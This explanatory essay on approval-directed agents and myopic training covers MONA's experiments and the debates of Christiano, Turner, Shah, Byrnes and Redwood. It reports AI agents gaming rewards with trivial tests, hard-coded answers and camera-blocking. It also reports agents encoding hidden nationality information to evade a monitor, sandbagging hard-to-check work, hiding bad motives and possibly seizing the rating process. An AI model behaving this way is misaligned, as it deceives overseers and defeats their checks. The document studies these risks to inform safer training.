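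Disturbing the network's internal values at most squares made little difference. But at the square where the network's own next piece would land after the opponent's reply, disturbing them at one stage of the calculation reduced its preference for the right move by an amount that would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. A simple program trained to read the network's internal values also identified that later move correctly 92% of the time in positions with a single best line of play.

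*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although how far ahead it looks varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that this look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, because the network's learned preferences can override it.

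Leela learned by playing against itself, not from an overseer's approval, so these experiments don't test myopic training. They show that a system can consider later moves internally even when it outputs only one move and nobody programmed it to look ahead, but they don't establish that it has goals about those later moves beyond using them to choose the present one.

This difference was Hubinger's reason for caring about myopia. A system that gives no weight to the future has no reason to behave well during training just so it can pursue other aims later. He thought developers might produce such a system even with training that isn't myopic. Ngo was open to this, but complained that nobody had defined myopic thinking precisely enough to say which kind of training would lead to it.

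## Experiments with short-sighted training on far-sighted approval

Ngo and Shah debated myopic training in 2020, mainly through thought experiments. Five years later, Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, tested it. They trained agents with a method they called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and compared them with ordinarily trained agents.

MONA is meant to prevent some of the *reward hacking* that an overseer would miss. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designers would object to if they understood it. Developers usually respond to a hack by changing the reward once they notice it, which works only while they can still notice hacks.

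### Where the foresight comes from

In situation *s*, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

R(*s*, *a*) + E[γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

R(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the present step, and R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps after it. An agent trained with MONA learns to maximize

R(*s*, *a*) + A(*s*, *a*).

A(*s*, *a*) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing the outcome.

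Ordinary training reinforces the actions that led to a later reward, whether or not anyone understands how they helped. MONA doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions, so an action is rewarded for its later effects only if the overseer foresaw them. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but each step has to make sense to the overseer when the agent takes it.

Scoring single steps is not enough for this. Many developers already do it, under the name *process supervision*, but they usually train on the sum of the scores over the whole task, so the agent learns both to satisfy the check at each step and to exploit the final score. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) offers some independent evidence that how the scores are added up matters. Models that learned from the final outcome behaved most like a policy that plans to the end of the task, and models that learned from one-step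 scores behaved most like a policy that looks one step ahead. When the researchers added step scores in a way that left the best overall strategy unchanged, the models still behaved like full planners.

### Hacks in one step and hacks in several

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack *multi-step* if reaching the high total takes at least two of its steps together and none of those steps is enough alone. Suppose an agent writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. Its first score depends only on whether the tests are correct, and its second is the share of the tests that the program passes. The first score counts for a tenth as much as the second, as in one of the experiments, but the other figures are invented.

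| | Ten varied tests | One trivial test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected score for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because 1.1 is more than 0.8. A MONA agent compares only 0.1 with 0.1 when it writes the tests, so it gains nothing by making them trivial, even if the overseer doesn't realize that trivial tests are a problem.

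The agent can also cheat within the second step, by writing a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. MONA does nothing to discourage this kind of single-step hack. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar and colleagues reported that their agent sometimes did this, although a penalty for long programs made it a poor strategy. Flattery in a single reply is another example. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a conversational model that learned to get higher scores from its reward model by stacking several questions in one reply. It did so both when training covered one reply at a time and when it covered several turns.

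The case for MONA therefore depends on single-step hacks being less of a problem than multi-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single action is easier to evaluate than a long plan, has less effect on the world, and offers fewer chances to undermine the evaluation. They expect most single-step hacks to be useless rather than dangerous. Whether this holds depends on the size of a step. They advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately, and safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that would be for a strongly superhuman agent.

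### The theorem

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 3.1, is that when a MONA agent acts, it has a control incentive over the present state, reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them.

The proof uses the path test of Everitt and colleagues, in which a control incentive over a variable requires a chain of arrows from the decision through that variable to the score. In ordinary training, a chain runs from the action through the present and later states to every later reward, and all those rewards count towards the score. In the MONA diagram, no chain through later states reaches the score for the present action, because later rewards don't count towards it and no arrow leads from later states back to the present approval.

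Arthur therefore still has an incentive to make Hugh overrate the present action, as with the line of praise in answer C, but no longer has an incentive to use today's action to make Hugh rate more generously tomorrow. This result also depends on the missing arrow. If Hugh waits to see what happens before he rates, the arrow is restored and Arthur regains that incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent could stumble into the first half of a hack because it looks good by itself, and then exploit it. They consider such an accidental hack much less dangerous than one that training has searched for. They also show that longer horizons don't always bring higher rewards, using a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

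MONA finds the best policy if Hugh correctly forecasts how well the best possible agent would do after each action. If he instead forecasts how well he would do himself, the agent earns at least as much measured reward as he would, because it departs from the action he would take only for one he rates higher. This gives MONA an advantage over imitation, which at best matches him.

### Writing tests and then code

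The first experiment followed the pattern of the table. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash (a small Google language model from 2024), trained on 649 short programming problems. Another copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the tests covered the whole problem. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and evaluated the programs with high-quality tests that were not used in training.

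Google had already trained the model heavily on such problems, so it had little left to learn. To make room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the agent explored.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was often hacking its reward. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. It earned high rewards but did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower reward in training but did better on the separate tests, although both agents received the same feedback and both had tried the hack during training.

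The result shows that MONA didn't teach the agent to write trivial tests, but not that it taught the agent to write good ones. The score didn't measure coverage, so it didn't reward either agent for including varied cases. The MONA agent's tests probably stayed varied because the model already tended to write them that way. If a model began with bad habits that the overseer didn't penalize, MONA might leave them in place.

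### Loan decisions under a monitor

In the second experiment, the agent reviewed invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It first wrote a summary of each one that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. Then it accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalized any mention of nationality or allusion to it.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The best possible average reward without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

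In five runs, MONA agents scored about 0.4, while ordinary agents scored close to perfect and the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. To test whether nationality explained the difference, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and kept everything else the same, including the decision they counted as correct. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents' reward hardly changed. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality in their summaries without mentioning it. As far as Farquhar and colleagues knew, nobody had previously shown a language model learning to encode information in this way under standard reinforcement learning.

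In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it. The agent still conveyed nationality indirectly, which suggests that the penalty wasn't what taught it to hide what it was doing. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so it explored other ways to pass the information on.

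Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this was really a multi-step hack by giving each agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting the copy decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries would have swayed almost any reader. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which means that how it wrote summaries and how it read them had adapted to each other.

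A reader of the blog post wondered whether MONA was any better than letting the overseer model choose the actions. In the loan experiment, the agent started as the same model that did the monitoring and got better at the real task during training, so it learned something the overseer couldn't already do. The improvement came partly from feedback on whether each decision was correct, which no language model had to supply. The coding experiment is weaker evidence on this question, because the prompt handicapped the agent but not the model that scored it.

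### A camera that ends the game

Both language model experiments had only two steps. To study longer tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid world based on a 2015 design by Stuart Armstrong. An agent on a four-by-four board can push two boxes towards a hole. Each box that falls in adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can collect the reward for both.

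The second box is worth 1, so the hack increases total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An episode lasts only 50 steps, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will block the camera whenever it can.

The overseer in this experiment was a formula. The researchers computed a policy that pushes in exactly one box and used its expected future reward as the approval. They then varied how many steps the agent itself looked ahead. With perfect approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task as intended, but agents increasingly blocked the camera as their horizons lengthened.

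They also added random noise to the approval. With more noise, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, which moved it closer to the horizons at which it would hack. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without hacking, but a developer who doesn't know what the hack is would struggle to find that horizon. The range of safe horizons was wider when the hack required more boxes to block the camera. Removing the approval led to less hacking than very noisy approval did, but the agent then needed a longer horizon to get anything done. Inaccurate approval can evidently push a short-sighted agent into a hack that it would not otherwise have looked for.

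An agent might avoid a hack because it never happened to try it during training, not because it lacked an incentive to use it. To test this, the researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. This result supports the theorem's explanation better than the others do.

The experiments are all limited because the researchers designed the tasks to make multi-step hacks likely and easy to see. They also reported a failed experiment with a series of auctions, in which they expected two ordinary agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled into it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

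### Approval that depends on what happens

A natural way to improve the overseer's forecasts is to find out what the action leads to. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rated each summary by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the "correct" decision. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its later self, but the hack returned because it learned to coordinate with the copy. It wrote summaries that led the copy to use nationality without any instruction to do so.

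The paper arranges possible sources of approval in rough order of safety, with the safest first:

| How the overseer arrives at a rating | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help him finish the task himself | The agent learns only plans that he could complete |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent learns only plans whose benefits he can foresee |
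| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a hack to score well and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task himself in a simulator | The agent may nudge him into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent learns any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome | MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

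The main language model experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases.

The table shows why the researchers don't want the overseer, Hugh, to rate actions with an accurate simulator of the future, even though it would improve his forecasts. If a plan's result only looked good because of a hack he couldn't recognize, he would see a result he liked in the simulator and approve the first step of the hack. The blog post still listed prediction markets as an acceptable source of approval. A reader objected that traders might correctly guess that a plan would score well without understanding why, and the researchers have since advised against using such predictors.

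Under MONA, therefore, the overseer in Ngo's example about a novel may not run a copy of the agent to the end of the book. This restriction doesn't answer Ngo's broader point, because an overseer who can foresee the propaganda without help would be swayed in the same way. Hugh's forecasts have to be good enough to guide the agent, but they may improve only through reasons he understands. It is not obvious that an overseer could meet both conditions on a difficult task.

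Shah was willing to relax the rule a little. For an agent that operates a computer, he suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens. He thought this was safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. For instance, an overseer who wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu would see the error and approve going back.

### A learned overseer

Perfect approval is available only in a toy world. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), independent researcher Nathan Heath repackaged the code for the camera world and replaced the perfect overseer with several imperfect ones. The most realistic overseer learned from examples. It used one simple model to predict whether an action belonged to a run with the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a run with a hack, and its rating was the difference between the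 two predictions.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Runs with the intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns come from data that Google DeepMind released with its code. They confirm the original experiment's findings, but they don't come from a new training run.

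The third column is harder to interpret. In about 88% of cases the agent neither hacked nor did the task, and an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The agent also had less than 0.2% of the original training, and most of Heath's configurations had only one run. Heath acknowledges that longer training might have made the agent competent or might have brought the hacking back. The learned overseer also needed examples labelled as hacks, although the main attraction of MONA is that the overseer doesn't have to recognize hacks.

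The study does show how much of the original success came from the approval. In the camera world, the perfect overseer already contained a complete solution to the task, as the overseer network did in the 2020 tampering experiment.

### Human ratings and long tasks

MONA closely resembles the training of chatbots on human ratings, which also scores each reply without counting later ones. The MONA researchers agree and see this as an advantage of that training, because it gives the chatbot no reason to set up a hack over several replies. On this view, developers give up this protection when they move from rating replies to rewarding the results of long tasks.

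MONA also allows a compromise between the two, in which the agent learns from the real rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval for everything beyond them. Unlike a discount factor, this version ignores all rewards after a fixed number of steps. Once the horizon is longer than one step, though, the agent's later choices affect the score for its current action, and Farquhar and colleagues found the resulting interactions hard to predict.

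Developers of agents have mostly trained on the outcome of the whole task instead of on approval of each step. *T1* (2026) describes how a 122-billion-parameter model was trained to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. Training passed the final score back over the whole task without discounting it, and individual turns earned no separate reward. The developers' main defence against reward hacking was to remove tasks that an agent could pass without doing the work.

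### Why the researchers advised waiting

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. The overseer's judgement limits a MONA agent as it limits Arthur, so the agent would probably never find a move like the one AlphaGo played that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They thought this limit was worth accepting only where the reward is unreliable and a hidden hack could do serious harm. At the time, developers could usually find a hack and correct the reward before it mattered.

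They recommended better monitoring first, but warned that an agent trained against a weak monitor may learn to evade it, as the agent trained with a tampering detector did in 2020. They imagined an agent that learns to make money by sending emails containing malicious code. If training penalizes it whenever a scanner finds the code, an ordinary agent may learn to disguise it. They expected a MONA agent not to, because disguising the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. This seems right if the penalty comes at a later step, but if it applies to the same step, evading the scanner is a single-step hack, and MONA offers no protection against those.

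In the discussion of the blog post, Shah wrote that there was not yet much serious reward hacking. This part of the argument for waiting is now weaker. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that agents commonly exploit tests and hard-code answers in software tasks, and lists MONA among the remedies. But hard-coding an answer takes only one step, so MONA would not prevent some of the most common hacks.

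Other critics doubt that the method could ever compete. In the discussion of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one critic ruled out MONA mainly because it would limit what an agent could do, and added that training for short-term results might still accidentally produce an agent with long-term desires. The published experiments can't settle the first objection because none of them used a task where ordinary training works well and long plans are essential.

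No test of MONA on larger language models seems to have appeared by late 2026, and most of the original team moved on to other projects. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still present MONA as a way to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks that an overseer can't detect. But most of their team's work on oversight is now on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a weaker judge.

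## Inside the agent: the approval model and what training on ratings produces

MONA determines which steps of a task earn a reward, but not how the agent chooses a step. An agent could always take the action Hugh would rate highest and still contain parts with goals of their own. In 2014, Christiano thought avoiding this was probably the most important problem left for later work on his proposal.

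### Two rules for internal steps

To predict how Hugh will rate its answer to the question about retirement savings, Arthur has to decide which facts to look up, which sums to do and which drafts to compare. If Arthur does a sum because it expects the result to improve its prediction, it is choosing a means to an end. As Christiano acknowledged in the original essay on Arbital, an agent that looks approval-directed "may have goals after all, on the inside".

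In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, he described two rules an agent could use for such decisions (the names here are not his). Under the *final-answer rule*, the agent chooses each internal step for its effect on V(*a*), Hugh's considered opinion of the agent's final answer *a*. Under the *step-by-step rule*, each internal decision *i* has its own function Vᵢ, which scores each option by how good a step Hugh would consider it.

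Suppose Arthur has drafted answer A, the correct calculation, and has time for one more step. It could check the sums, or it could look for a mistake that would make the answer more impressive and that Hugh would miss. The second step would lead to a new answer, D.

| Next internal step | Answer it leads to | Hugh's rating of the answer | Hugh's rating of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the sums | A (correct) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
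| Look for a mistake Hugh would miss | D (wrong but impressive) | 0.9 | 0 |

Arthur looks for the mistake under the final-answer rule, because 0.9 is more than 0.8, but checks the sums under the step-by-step rule. The step-by-step rule works even if Hugh would miss the mistake in D, as long as he disapproves of looking for mistakes he would miss. Christiano therefore expected that an agent following this rule would not exploit errors in Hugh's ratings, and thought it might serve Hugh better than one that simply maximizes his approval.

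When the essay reappeared in 2018, one reader objected that this only moves Hugh's errors down a level. In the table, Hugh can easily reject the bad step because its purpose is obviously bad. But Arthur could reach D by comparing a million more drafts and keeping the one with the highest predicted rating. Hugh might approve of that step because it sounds thorough, although the winning draft may well fool him. Someone replied that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process suggesting the steps, but conceded that a long enough search would find steps he misjudges even if that process were dumb.

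The step-by-step rule therefore protects Hugh only if he knows which ways of thinking are likely to mislead him. Christiano suggested that Hugh could approve only changes to Arthur's thinking that he can understand. But Christiano also hoped that many small approved steps would add up to decisions too subtle for Hugh to follow, which would let Arthur outperform him. Hugh could then check the steps but not the conclusion, and he would have to trust that his judgements of the steps are consistent with one another.

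Christiano preferred the step-by-step rule but didn't consider the final-answer rule especially dangerous. The internal planning lasts only as long as it takes to choose one action, and a harmful action should get a low rating. For the planning to cause a disaster, something irreversible would have to go wrong before Arthur acts. The only example he could think of, which he didn't take very seriously, was blackmail of one of Arthur's components. Someone might run many copies of Arthur's memory manager in settings that reward it for forgetting a particular fact, so that the real one forgets it too.

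His defence works if harmful actions get low ratings. In the table, D gets a high rating, and under the final-answer rule nothing inside Arthur counts against D.

### Where the rule has to stop

The step-by-step rule can't apply to everything a computer does. Checking whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one register (a small storage location in a processor) to another requires moving other numbers between registers. If each of those moves also needed a check, Arthur would never finish checking.

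Christiano replied that goal-directed agents have the same limit. A chess program follows instructions that a programmer chose because they help it win, without checking whether each step of its calculation will help. An approval-directed agent could likewise run on fixed instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose because they lead to approved behaviour.

One reader objected that each level of the agent seemed to solve the problem for the level above and then face it again. The reply was that the problem arises only if a goal-directed level lies below the lowest approval-directed one. A rule that moves numbers around has no goals, so it can't plot against anyone. A component that searches widely for whatever raises a score is more worrying, even if the components above it are approval-directed.

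Christiano's example of a small component that could be approval-directed was a function he had recently written to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. Instead of relying on a rule of thumb, he could have labelled some cases with the method he would use and trained a model to predict his choice, or to ask him when unsure. He admitted that such components may often be harder to build than goal-directed ones, because there is far more data about what leads to what than about what a particular person approves of. He also worried that a system built from approval-directed parts might not reliably be approval-directed itself.

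The step-by-step rule is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody chooses or rates their internal steps. Training adjusts a network's connections in whatever direction raises the score of its output. Christiano noted that this could be seen as a crude way of judging each internal step, but that if it is too crude, the system may in effect follow the final-answer rule. A chatbot trained on ratings of its replies seems to be such a system.

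Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer some steps to rate. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests rewarding models partly for how they reach decisions, using their written reasoning or tools that inspect their internal workings. It warns that these methods may be weak and that a model may overfit to them. Arthur, for example, could learn to write "check the sums" while looking for mistakes Hugh would miss.

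### What the approval model learns

Both rules depend on an approval model that stands in for Hugh, and it may learn something other than his judgement. In Demski's version, it may learn which number will appear under Hugh's name. *Stable Pointers to Value II* introduces this problem through a simpler failure, in which a network learns to recognize finished bridges from camera images. A system optimizing for the network's approval can play it a video of a bridge. People can label such tricks as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

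A better network would evaluate the system's model of the world instead of its camera footage. It would reject the video because that model contains no bridge. The same change would help an approval model. If it evaluates what Arthur expects an action to do, Arthur can't raise the rating by describing the action in a flattering way. But people still have to label the examples, so the approval model may learn to predict the label.

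The bridge example also shows a drawback of freezing the approval model to remove the incentive to influence Hugh. A frozen model can't learn about new tricks as Arthur gets better at finding them.

Yudkowsky feared that a model could learn a slightly wrong general rule about what people approve of. Christiano thought the model could avoid this error without any deep theory of human values, just by learning how people's words relate to their actions. For example, someone who says that a plan would be a catastrophic mistake generally won't carry it out. Christiano also doubted that a simple rule would fit the data, since the theory that people maximize expected utility, taken literally, can hardly reproduce a single human decision.

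Language models have since learned from huge amounts of text in which people explain their decisions, which makes his reply more convincing. He added that the model doesn't have to get a strange case right the first time, as long as it can detect its own uncertainty. But detecting uncertainty isn't always enough, because Arthur's rule averages over it. If Arthur gives a strange action a 90% chance of being rated 1 and a 10% chance of being rated 0, the expected rating is 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 for answer A.

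Hugh can change this by giving disasters ratings far below 0. He can also make Arthur ask him what he wants. Christiano recommended that when the stakes are high, Hugh sometimes give the best rating to asking, even if Arthur already knows the answer, so that Arthur would also ask when it wrongly thinks it knows.

### Searching for the approval model's mistakes

Even a good approval model becomes less reliable when an agent searches hard for high scores. Suppose the model's predictions are off by about 0.05 in either direction, with independent errors that follow a bell curve, and Arthur compares answers that Hugh would like equally. The winner will usually be one that the model overrates:

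| Answers compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24 |

This does no harm if the answers are equally good, but if some are worse, a wide search can pick one that Hugh would rate well below the best. Real errors are also unlikely to follow a bell curve. An approval model is probably least accurate on actions unlike the rated actions it was trained on, and a wide search finds many such actions.

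Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers should avoid building agents that aim for a high evaluation, including approval-directed agents. He imagined a mother who can choose whether her son will care about working hard or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A son who cares about her evaluation has a reason to look for behaviour that fools her. He doesn't have to tamper with anything, and she doesn't have to be present, because he can search for mistakes in his own mental picture of her.

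Turner thought this was worse than an ordinary error about values. He compared a person obsessed with pink diamonds to one obsessed with white diamonds, and expected that both would make diamonds if they became superhumanly intelligent. He did not expect the same of an equally intelligent AI that wanted a high evaluation of its diamond-making plans, because it could also get one by fooling the evaluator. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat smarter than the agent.

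The severity of this problem depends heavily on the number of options. Turner thought it would be mild for an approval-directed agent with a short list of actions, but expected a smart agent to find and exploit seriously misleading actions if each action could be three paragraphs of English. With 1,000 choices for each word, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ possible 200-word texts, and a question-answering system chooses from a set at least that large.

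Rohin Shah accepted the warning but not the conclusion. Nearly every proposal he thought might help relies on people for information about what is good, and the agent can learn the wrong thing from them. The mother who tries to make her son care about hard work may instead get a boy who loves difficult challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. An AI whose trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for the real thing may come to want pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them as cleverly as it would have pursued real ones. Shah argued that you have to compare both risks before preferring one design.

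He also thought that an evaluator only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. The evaluator could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself. Considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because the process that generates them may already favour misleading ones.

Turner replied to this last point that an agent's history shapes which plans occur to it. An animal welfare activist and a businessman come up with different ideas, as well as judging them by different standards. An agent rewarded in training for raising an evaluator's score will tend to think of plans such as studying how the evaluator works, whereas an agent trained to care about diamonds will mostly think about diamonds. The second agent might still stumble on a plan that fools its own judgement, but it would do so without looking for one.

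Turner admitted that he couldn't precisely define the difference between the two kinds of agent. A later commenter compared them to ordinary people and hedonists. People generally do what feels to them like a good idea, so a feeling guides all their plans, but only a hedonist plans in order to have the feeling. Predicted approval could likewise guide Arthur's choice without being his goal. An agent following Christiano's rule could be of either kind, but one that takes "the action with the highest expected rating" becomes more like the hedonist as the number of possible actions grows.

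### Pride as an approval model

People may already have something like an approval model that works without this kind of search. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, argues that pride serves as one. In his example, a man called Alex takes pride in his honesty. When Alex thinks of himself as honest, he immediately feels good, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive he calls *Approval Reward*. The drive becomes attached to honesty because someone Alex greatly admires, again called Hugh, thinks honesty is good.

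Alex would love to have the real Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest. But while Alex is still considering the plan, he imagines how Hugh would react to it, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. So the plan feels bad to Alex even if he is sure it would succeed.

An approval-directed agent is supposed to escape the hard problem of wireheading because the judge rates a plan before the plan can affect him. Byrnes concludes that the design is compatible with a powerful general intelligence, because some people sometimes work this way. He points out that they may act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that the people they love will despise them for it. Someone who was only planning to win future approval would have no reason to do this.

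The analogy is less reassuring about how reliable such an agent would be. Byrnes concedes that Alex may deceive Hugh anyway if other considerations outweigh his pride. An AI would have the same weakness if approval were only one of its motives. People also deceive themselves. Someone who wants to lie and still feel proud can persuade himself that Hugh would understand, which amounts to searching for a flaw in the imagined judge. Alex probably does this less than he could, partly because he isn't clever enough to find every excuse.

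Byrnes leaves unsolved two problems that he takes from Demski. The first is that the imagined judge may differ from the real one. Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values, even if that belief is wrong, and one commenter saw no feedback that would correct the difference. The second is that the judge may change. Another commenter asked what would happen if copies of an AI came to care about one another's approval instead of people's.

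The other problem is competence, because the imagined overseer can't evaluate ideas he doesn't understand. Pride doesn't seem to help much here, since it guides a scientist's conduct more than the content of the science. For example, a physicist may be honest because he admires Jesus, but he doesn't ask what Jesus would think of an equation. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether the human example leads to a solution to either problem.

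### Three motives behind the same scores

Designers can't directly give a language model pride or any other motive. They train it on ratings and then have to find out what motives the training produced. At least three kinds of model could earn the same high ratings. One aims to do the work in the way Hugh would approve of. Another aims for the rating itself. A third has some unrelated aim and seeks high ratings because it predicts that developers will release a model that scores well or leave it unchanged.

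| Situation | Model that wants to do approved work | Model that wants the rating | Model that plays along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh can check the work | Does it well | Does it well | Does it well |
| Hugh can't check the work | Tries to do it well | Makes it look good | Makes it look good, and may sabotage it |
| Developers offer a high rating for admitting bad motives | Has none to admit | Admits them | Hides them |

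Only the model whose goal is to do approved work has no goals about the overseer. The model whose goal is a high rating has one by definition, and the model that cooperates to achieve some other goal has acquired one as a means to it.

Redwood Research uses the term *fitness-seeking* for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. A fitness-seeking model might want to get a high reward on its current task, to have training reinforce each of its actions, or to be deployed. Redwood thinks training could plausibly produce these motives because they are simple and lead to high scores on every kind of task. It contrasts them with the motives of a *classic schemer*, a model that cooperates in order to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. A model that wants to be deployed comes close to scheming, since it may hide its misbehaviour to stay deployed.

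A model can also have more than one of these motives, so it may not fit any single column of the table. Redwood expects much of the danger to come from models that are partly fitness-seeking and otherwise well-meaning.

### Evidence from current models

Redwood bases its concern on the behaviour of current models, which write programs that return the expected test answers, train other models on the data meant for testing those models, and play down problems in their work. Redwood describes this misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking, and calls its analysis of where this leads speculative.

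These examples show that models get good scores on tasks by doing things their developers don't want, but they don't establish that the models want the scores. A model that was often rewarded for making tests pass may have learned a habit of making tests pass, which it could follow without thinking about a rating. New kinds of cheating are better evidence that a model wants the scores, because a model that finds a way to raise its score that it never used in training was more likely looking for one.

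Poor work on tasks that are hard to check can also have several causes. Redwood fears that fitness-seeking models will do AI safety research that looks impressive but isn't, because they put effort only into what someone might check. But it acknowledges that a model may do such work badly because it has had little practice, since developers can't easily reward work they can't evaluate. A model may also make little effort because training penalized long answers.

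Models' written reasoning offers a more direct view. OpenAI has described models *metagaming*, or reasoning about how a test or training works and what it rewards, instead of only about the task. Some of its examples come from evaluations built by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. In some scenarios, by the end of a period of capabilities-focused training, this reasoning had become so elaborate that OpenAI had trouble telling whether the model believed it was being trained or tested.

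The reasoning could also be wrong. In a test where the model should refuse dangerous instructions, it may correctly recognize that its alignment is being tested but conclude that following every instruction will be rewarded. This resembles an approval-directed agent with a bad approval model, because the model incorrectly predicts what the people behind the test want to see.

Such reasoning shows that a model can represent what gets rewarded and treat it as relevant to its decision, but it doesn't show why the model treats it as relevant. A student who asks what the examiner is looking for may only want the mark, or may be trying to understand an unclear question. The written reasoning may also omit some of what influenced the decision.

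Ward and colleagues test whether an agent intends an outcome by asking whether it would act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. Developers could apply this test by promising a model the maximum score whatever it does and seeing whether it still cheats. If it stops, it was probably cheating for the score, and if it continues, habit is a better explanation. Redwood proposes something similar for practical reasons. It suggests developers *satiate* fitness-seeking models by giving them most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate.

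The experiment has two weaknesses. The model has to believe the promise, and it may not if developers have lied to it before. A model that cooperates only to serve another aim might also stop cheating, because it no longer needs to take the risk.

### What a rating-seeker might do later

A model whose only goal is a high rating is in some ways what Christiano hoped to get by making the agent care about one action at a time. Redwood thinks it would be easier to deal with than a schemer because its goal is easy to satisfy. Copies of it don't share a goal, since each seeks a high score for itself, and one copy would report another's misconduct for a reward. It also can't wait for a better opportunity to cheat, so developers are likely to catch it early.

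But it serves whoever controls the rating. Christiano worried that an outsider might enter ratings in Hugh's place, and Redwood describes a similar danger for trained models. Another AI or a person seeking power could promise a rating-seeker a reward for its help. The promise would be credible if they looked likely to win, since the reward would take almost no resources to provide. A capable enough model might also decide that it can't rely on people to keep rating it well, and take control of the rating process.

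A rating-seeker's behaviour is especially hard to predict when nobody is rating it. After release, a model may have good evidence that it is not being trained and that no score exists. It might act as if it were still in training, fall back on other motives, or start to reflect on what it really wants. Redwood worries most about reflection, because it could produce a longer-term goal that one copy could pass on to others through shared notes or code.

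Trying to train away rating-seeking can make things worse. If developers penalize the cheating they catch, they favour models that cheat where nobody looks, as happened with the tampering detector in 2020. Redwood argues that repeated rounds of this favour models that care about how they appear to developers over the long run, which brings them closer to scheming. Offering models rewards for admitting bad motives has a similar drawback. If developers withdraw every model that confesses, the models left in use will include those that had bad motives and didn't admit them.

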